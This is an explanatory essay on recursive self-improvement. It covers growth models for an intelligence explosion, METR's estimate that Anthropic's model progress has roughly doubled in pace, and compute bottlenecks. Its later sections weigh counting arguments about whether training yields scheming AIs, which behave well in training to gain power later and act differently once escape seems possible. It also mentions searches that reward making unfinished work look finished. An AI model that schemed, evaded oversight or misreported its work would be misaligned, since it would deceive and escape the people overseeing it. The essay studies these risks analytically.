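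If each generation takes at least a month, because someone has to build and test the new machines, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and then one month each. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original version, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. With a minimum of six months, they are 16 times as fast at month 48 and 64 times as fast a year later. Growth becomes exponential in both cases, and the minimum time per generation determines whether people could hope to keep up.

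A floor doesn't always slow growth to an exponential. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to Jones's model, so that an improvement enlarges the research workforce only some time after its discovery. They prove that such a delay, however short, rules out infinite growth at a finite date. But with a three-month delay and the average λ and β from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability had reached a thousand times its starting level by that point, it would reach a million times that starting level 6.4 months later and a trillion times after another 6.4 months. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and their proof assumes that no faster loop runs alongside the delayed one.

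Growth as extreme as this needs an enormous number of new researchers to do useful work at the same time. Jones's model assumes they can, because λ stays constant however many there are. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible changes, make them, test them and start again with what they have learned. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but it doesn't shorten an experiment whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

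Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard conclusion holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. AIs doing research have an advantage because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and notes without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but a workforce that keeps multiplying can outgrow any finite increase.

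### From human speed to a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops are already very short, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An AI that keeps redesigning the software around a fixed model may find several improvements, but will then probably run out until someone changes the model.

If each trip round the loop improves capability by a fixed percentage and takes at least some minimum time, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the time per trip falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the time per trip reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much steeper. Finally capability levels off near some ceiling. If human research doubled capability every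 year and automated research doubled it every month, the third phase could bring a thousandfold gain in ten months at a constant growth rate.

The equation for a ceiling is a small addition to the one for exponential growth:

*dA/dt = kA − kA²/K*

*K* is the ceiling on capability. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be without one. At half the ceiling it is 50% slower, and at the ceiling it stops. Faster kinds of growth can level off in a similar way.

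Nobody knows where the ceiling on self-improvement is, and there may be several. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. A much lower ceiling might come from the energy available in one solar system, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data for some skills. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Ord sees no reason why an intelligence explosion must end close to perfect rationality, or why two explosions should end at the same level. Chan and colleagues accept that acceleration must eventually stop at physical and computational limits. The argument about safety depends on whether these limits are far above human ability, which the equations can't determine.

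### The curve depends on the yardstick

It is unclear what *A* should measure. Two people who agree on which of any two AI systems is more capable can still disagree about how to put numbers on the difference. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But we could also define strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of strength in this sense, so the same programs have improved exponentially in strength.

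Moravec's 1999 model has a similar pair of measures, computer speed and the world's knowledge. He assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. When computers do the research, speed follows the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and both speed and knowledge become infinite at time 1. At time 0.99, speed has risen a hundredfold but knowledge is only 4.6 on his scale, so a plot of knowledge would show little sign of what was coming.

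In this case, though, both people would expect the singularity on the same date, because when a quantity grows past every finite level, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that the choice between such measures can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite. The choice of measure also changes the value of *r*. If one person's score is the square of another's, a growth exponent of 1.3 on the first scale becomes 1.6 on the second. The ratio λ/β stays the same, which is a good reason to estimate it, as Tadepalli does, when technology has no natural unit.

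Other measures can go to infinity when nothing about the AI is infinite. Engineers often describe a machine by the average time it runs before it fails, and this average goes to infinity if an AI's reliability at some task rises to 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon published by the research organisation METR has a similar weakness. This horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI never fails at the kinds of task in the test. But it might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

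### Why a record of growth can't show that it will become infinite

An AI's monthly growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose its capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month. Capability would then grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), which is finite at every date. In the simple growth equation, however, the percentage rises only if *r* is above 1, which implies a singularity.

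More months of data would not settle whether growth becomes infinite, because that depends on its whole future course, including how far the generation time can eventually fall. Any finite record fits some curves that have a singularity and others that level off the following year. This was true even of the two thousand years of figures behind the 1960 population model.

It is easier to tell whether growth is accelerating now, but the answer may come late. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the original rate, and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement doubles capability, and λ and β have the average values from Chan and colleagues, the observer needs to see roughly eight or nine improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time before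 the singularity remains. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs about 130 improvements by Li and colleagues' formula, and some 60% of the time still remains. Real observers would do worse, because they see published papers and released models, often well after the improvements behind them.

Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling. He suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models and for the reinforcement learning that follows. A company that had cut the time between models from six months to one month would have removed much of the delay that keeps its loop slow, even if its capability scores had not yet started to rise faster.

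## How strong the loop is in AI research today

AI companies publish almost none of the figures needed to calculate a growth exponent for their research. Outsiders have instead estimated the strength of each link in the loop and multiplied the estimates together, and in September 2026 the result was a loop somewhat too weak to sustain itself. They have also begun to measure how fast a company's models improve. In November, METR, which publishes the time horizon, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both results could be right, because the faster improvement may have depended on the rapid growth in AI companies' staff and computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without such growth.

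Both estimates rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a variant of it. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on the same ones, so Epoch AI uses the available scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The size of a point is arbitrary, but for a sense of scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

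### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links and describe each by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%.

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train.
2. More efficient algorithms make more capable models.
3. More capable models add to research effort, alongside human researchers and the computing power they use for experiments.

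Progress keeps speeding up on its own if these numbers multiply to more than 1, after the first is adjusted for new ideas getting harder to find. The adjusted number is the ratio λ/β from the equations above, and when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 estimate had algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and staff numbers and computing power were growing at roughly the same rate. The ratio is therefore about 1, so research effort has to double each time efficiency does, or progress will slow.

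The link from efficiency to capability is the best measured in the loop. Across existing models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

They found almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add. When efficiency doubles, models gain 4.5 points. Those points must double research effort, or roughly 15% per point, to keep the next doubling of efficiency from taking longer. Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

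A generous estimate of how close the company might be starts with a survey of engineers for the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) of Claude Mythos Preview. The engineers thought that Claude made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain, and one trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points is an increase of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress slows unless the company adds researchers or chips.

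Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, and people are only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points could be worth more because the gain per point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples, the ratio is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which 9% already exceeds. The central values that Chan and colleagues use for the same ratio, 1.2 to 1.9, put the threshold between about 8% and 13%. It could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July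 2026 that the share of its research computing power that goes to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster and progress hasn't sped up to match, the ratio is below 1, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which figures matter, because it can't firmly establish whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

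Better algorithms also may not be able to stand in for more computing power. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at 1.5-fold. One explanation is that some improvements help only when there is enough computing power to use them. In the extreme case, a company whose stock of chips stopped growing would keep finding better algorithms but eventually gain nothing from them. A less worrying explanation is that researchers looked for improvements that suit large models because they knew larger models were coming. If so, they could look for other kinds once growth stopped.

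### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but on their figures the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

The fourfold productivity gain could account for the whole difference. Cunningham and colleagues use it as a ceiling, to show that even an exaggerated gain would not make the loop run away. With the other values in the chain unchanged, Naam's range implies 1.5% to 3% more research effort per ECI point, or a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. Anyone who thinks AI had helped research by about that much should agree with him. Naam also stresses that each step of progress takes more resources than the last, and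 a lower return to research weakens the loop too. If the return were ½ instead of 1, the loop would have to be about 3.5 times stronger to run away, even with the fourfold gain.

A total gain of 1.3 is consistent with people saying they work four times as fast, because individual gains can speed up overall progress by much less. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* starts from the estimate that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and that work is only one input to better algorithms, because experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress, with larger training runs and more data providing the rest. Together, these factors reduce the speed-up in overall progress to about 1.15 to 1.2.

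Part of Naam's case is out of date. He wrote in late September that there were no signs of acceleration, but six weeks later METR reported one at Anthropic.

### What surveys and code counts can show

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from asking them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on other evidence. It also objected that the report overlooked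 how much AI could speed up AI research before automating all of it.

The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview drew similar complaints. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists basic facts readers would need, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an internal survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. He concludes that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain how good Mythos was.

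Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but the amount engineers write depends on how useful extra code is as well as how much AI speeds up coding. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to infer the productivity gain from Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output would have risen more than eightfold if the speed-up and the value of extra code were both very large, and less if neither were, which leaves two possibilities. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while engineers had little use for more code and spent the time they saved on other work. Or the speed-up may have been smaller and extra code valuable. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents make the individual researcher more than twice as productive.

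The weak point in Kwa's calculation is the eightfold figure, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If engineers now merge code that is longer or less useful per line, the calculation starts from too large a number. Like the surveys, the calculation also concerns individuals, whose gains speed up the company's progress by a smaller amount.

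By October, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the estimate were accurate, a twelvefold gain would only just reach the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model if it came from an increase of 16 ECI points. The latest internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain per point would still be below the threshold.

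### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could measure how fast the models improve instead of relying on how productive people feel. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Two METR employees, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, co-wrote the September calibration, so the two estimates don't come from wholly separate groups.

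The blogger thezvi quotes the resulting report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

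Newspapers described this as two years of progress in one. METR's claim is nearly the same but covers only scores on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and models can improve on such tasks faster than they become useful. One of METR's *Notes* reports that when code changes by recent AI agents pass a standard coding benchmark, the maintainers of software projects would still reject roughly half of them. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

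The confidence interval also doesn't cover every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the drop may be because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The press also reported that AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up. That figure comes from METR, which gave about 80% as a guess with substantial uncertainty. If the guess is right, Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before with AI, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without it. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

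METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If compute kept growing at its old pace, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that better algorithms provided 60% to 80% of earlier progress. If so, and if everything else continued as before, algorithms would have to be improving 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

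Readers can't check how METR reached its view of the causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to combine them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

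METR's access also showed how cautiously Anthropic had worded an earlier report. The public version, from August, described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

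### A single jump or a rising pace

AI progress had sped up once before, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Epoch AI found that three of the four capability measures it examined, including the ECI, accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

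The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, that the earlier acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change of pace in 2024, then sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore roughly doubled once, and the leading models overall are not improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. He suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI had gone through earlier. Both companies may have sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

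METR partly allows for this. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. A new training method would raise the pace once, making the trend a steeper straight line, while a strengthening loop would keep raising the pace, making the trend curve upward. A single year of scores from only a few models can't easily distinguish the two.

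Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, and a larger model can score higher without any improvement in research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data with a jump when Mythos arrived. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, as METR had argued, but a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. If so, the lasting speed-up would be somewhat smaller than METR's central estimate.

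thezvi extrapolates from the report to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year, with no clear bottlenecks in the way, though he calls the extrapolation naive. It needs the pace to keep rising, and so far the public data show only that the pace has risen.

### If computing power stopped growing

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also concerns Anthropic, whose computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a runaway driven by software alone would have to rely on the chips it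 already had.

The shortage would probably appear first in experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train the models it released and about 90% for other training runs.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. It looks at how AI companies reacted when the price of computing power changed relative to the cost of researchers. If companies buy far more computing power per researcher when it gets cheaper, they can largely replace one with the other, but if they keep about the same mix whatever the prices, they need both.

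Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers on whether computing power can replace researchers, depending on how they measured it. When they counted all computing power equally, it was a good substitute for researchers, so an explosion driven by software would be possible. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models, experiments and researchers were complements, so a shortage of experiments would hold back progress. The largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. Some ideas work equally well on small models, while others may need a test at full scale, and nobody knows how much of AI research falls into each group.

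Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. The company could make this experiment cheaper by using AI agents instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, computing power would not yet be much of a bottleneck. To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two answers, the company would also have to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because the answers differ on whether research needs more computing power as models grow.

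Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down when it reaches a part of the work that AI doesn't help with. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up using almost no computing power, the total falls by no more than half. Other improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double in speed, however many agents work on it. Agents are most likely to find gains where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, which is also where people can most easily mistake a short burst of progress for a lasting acceleration.

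In practice companies can add to their stock of chips, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026, but he doubted that this could last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the customers. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calculation because they consider it slower. The loop depends on factories, power supplies and permission to build, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects.

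## How small the set of safe programs is and how a search lands in it

Even a strong self-improvement loop is dangerous only if the programs it produces are likely to be unsafe. Yudkowsky expects them to be unsafe because he thinks very few useful self-improving programs are safe. But the outcome also depends on how the search chooses among programs.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 useful self-improving programs and 10 of them are safe. Someone who picks blindly, with an equal chance for each program, gets a safe one once in 100,000 tries. Now suppose a search is 100,000 times as likely to pick any given safe program as any given unsafe one. The ten safe programs then have a combined weight of 1,000,000, against 999,990 for all the unsafe ones, so the search succeeds about half the time. In general,

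*odds of finding a safe program = (safe programs ÷ unsafe programs) × how strongly the search favours each safe one*

Even if most programs are safe, a search can still be likely to pick an unsafe one. If 900,000 of the million are safe but the search is 100 times as likely to pick any given unsafe program as any given safe one, it picks a safe program only about 8% of the time. This could happen if the search rewards something that unsafe programs do better, such as making unfinished work look finished.

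A series of modest tests can produce a preference of 100,000 to 1 for safe programs. Suppose there are ten safe programs and a million unsafe ones, every safe program passes every test, and each test catches half of the remaining unsafe programs. After seventeen tests, only about eight unsafe programs remain beside the ten safe ones. But if 1% of the unsafe programs can pass any test, about 10,000 will remain however many tests people add, and the chance of picking a safe program will never rise above about 0.1%. Much of the disagreement about the safe target is about whether some programs behave well on every test people can safely run and badly afterwards, and how often a search would find them.

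### A share of what?

Nobody can replace these invented numbers with real ones, and it isn't even clear what to count. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. The fraction of an infinite set of minds that is safe is undefined until someone decides how to weight them. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if they are listed in the usual order, but only one in ten is even if the list repeats a pattern of nine odd numbers and then one even number. Both lists include every whole number.

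The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a random straight line crosses the circle. The chance that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks that part's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks that part's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely. The post concludes that "random" means nothing until someone describes the process that does the choosing, and that the share of friendly AIs similarly depends on how one represents the possible AIs.

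A commenter replied that this makes little difference, because nearly every way of weighing the possibilities makes friendly AIs rare unless someone builds facts about people into it. Of all the possible settings of an enormous neural network's weights, some would give a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. That is plausible if the settings are chosen at random. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but real animals of that intelligence usually have legs because evolution selected for them. Nobody knows how hard it would be to build a process that selects as reliably for not killing people.

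In the commenter's own estimates, too, the chance of getting a friendly network depends mostly on the search. The commenter, who said the numbers were made up on the spot, gave a random network practically no chance of being friendly, a network first trained on human text perhaps 20%, and the same network after further training perhaps 50%.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that so few possible proteins work that evolution could never have found them. But evolution found working proteins because they helped organisms survive, so the comparison is reassuring about AI only if something in the search similarly rewards harmlessness.

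### Goertzel's reply and the answer to it

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the best-known objection to reasoning from random minds. In 2010 he was arguing with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, over what he named its "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. In an essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he said he had never seen a clear argument for this and put one together himself:

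1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose them.
3. A sudden runaway is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level.
4. A runaway that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

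Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a lot over time and already take many forms.

Goertzel objected to using the random-mind premise at all in a course he was teaching at Rutgers University the same year. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) includes his description of the exchange. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer, had told the students that a superhuman AI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of friendliness. When Goertzel asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from mind space has practically no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then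 raise it with care and make it part of society. By his account, Salamon then argued only that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by 2012, conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him.

Goertzel (2015) repeated the objection in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, though he granted that human-friendly minds are probably a small fraction of physically possible minds. He added that if people engineer and teach a mind, its descendants won't be random either.

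Goertzel is right that designers favour some programs over others, but his reply leaves open whether they favour the safe ones strongly enough. A search can be far from random and still miss the safe programs, because a shared mistake may lead all the designers to the same unsafe one.

Sotala (2012) responded directly within weeks in the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, accepting Goertzel's complaint and trying to show that even an AI with friendly-looking goals, a human-like design and a caring upbringing would probably turn out unfriendly. To give an AI a goal such as making people happy, its designers also have to give it the concepts in the goal. People can't define most of their concepts precisely, and their behaviour fits many different definitions. An AI without human instincts would therefore probably learn slightly different concepts, and a powerful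 AI would exploit the difference. Designers couldn't find the mistake in advance because they can't read an AI's concepts directly.

A critic objected in the comments that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would work out what its makers meant. The critic's example was Google Maps, which takes people to the restaurant they had in mind without understanding anything about restaurants. Sotala replied that an AI doesn't read its programming as an instruction and then interpret it, just as hungry people don't ask what evolution was trying to achieve and stop being hungry if the answer no longer applies.

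Language models have weakened one part of Sotala's argument by learning human concepts from text well enough to discuss happiness, consent or fairness much as people do. In 2012 that seemed very hard to achieve. The reply about hunger still holds, because a model can know exactly what people mean by honesty without being honest. We still need to explain how training connects what a model knows to what it does.

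### The counting argument about trained networks

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a counting argument to the networks that training might produce. He defines a schemer as an AI that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, since an AI can pursue its goal better if it gets through training unchanged. A network that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high score. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

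Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that learns to add two whole numbers below 10,000 has to handle 100 million pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible tables of answers has about 430 million digits. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on only 992 problems. Nearly every table that agrees with those 992 answers is wrong almost everywhere else. If the counting argument were sound, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised to them.

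Some networks do well on their training examples and badly on new ones, and ordinary training passes close to them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks like this. The networks had near-perfect training scores but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training ended at a nearby network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

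Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. A die lands on each face equally often because people make dice that way, and it almost never comes to rest on a corner, although that is also a possible position. They also doubt that a trained AI has a separate "goal slot" that training fills from a list of possible goals. They think an AI learns many habits that suit particular situations, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of those habits. They may be right about how networks work, but that isn't much comfort by itself, because a set of habits can do harm whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

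Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still score well, so without a specific reason why training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that people could have argued in the same way that networks would merely memorise their training data, which experiments have disproved. But Carlsmith's conclusion is more modest than the one they attack. His report put the chance of scheming at about 25%, supposing that developers use ordinary training methods to build goal-directed AIs capable of it. Comparing an enormous set of schemers with a tiny set of non-schemers would have given a figure close to 100%.

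The parody refutes any argument that goes straight from a count to a prediction, but it has less bearing on schemers in particular. Training adjusts weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same table of answers. A simple rule such as addition may correspond to far more settings than a random-looking table does. If so, counting settings would have predicted that the network learns to add. Nobody knows what result the same count would give for schemers.

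Researchers can also detect memorisation more easily than scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples gets new ones wrong, so people notice and change their methods, and they have had decades to do so. A schemer gives good answers to new examples because it is trying to pass. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, or it would have no economic use. That is good evidence that training finds useful networks, which Yudkowsky doesn't dispute. But all 1,000,000 programs in the worked example above are useful, whether or not they are safe.

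Their argument about the search itself is stronger. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. If that tendency is strong in large models, it favours non-schemers for a reason unrelated to counting.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A perfect test for safety would make the size of the set of safe programs matter much less, since people could discard unsafe programs until they found a safe one. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such test exists. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

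For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P in a sealed-off part of the computer and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if P eventually finishes, so a checker that could tell whether it deletes them could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

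The theorem applies equally to properties that nearly all programs have and properties that hardly any have, so it can't be used to work out how rare safe programs are. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or using a checker that rejects any program it can't settle. For example, a checker that approves only programs with no instruction capable of deleting files will never approve one that deletes them, though it will also reject some harmless programs that contain such an instruction but never reach it. Those rejections are acceptable to someone who needs one good program and doesn't have to classify every program, as long as some of the approved programs are useful.

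In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. They designed the program with the proof in mind, and the proof still ran to about 200,000 lines.

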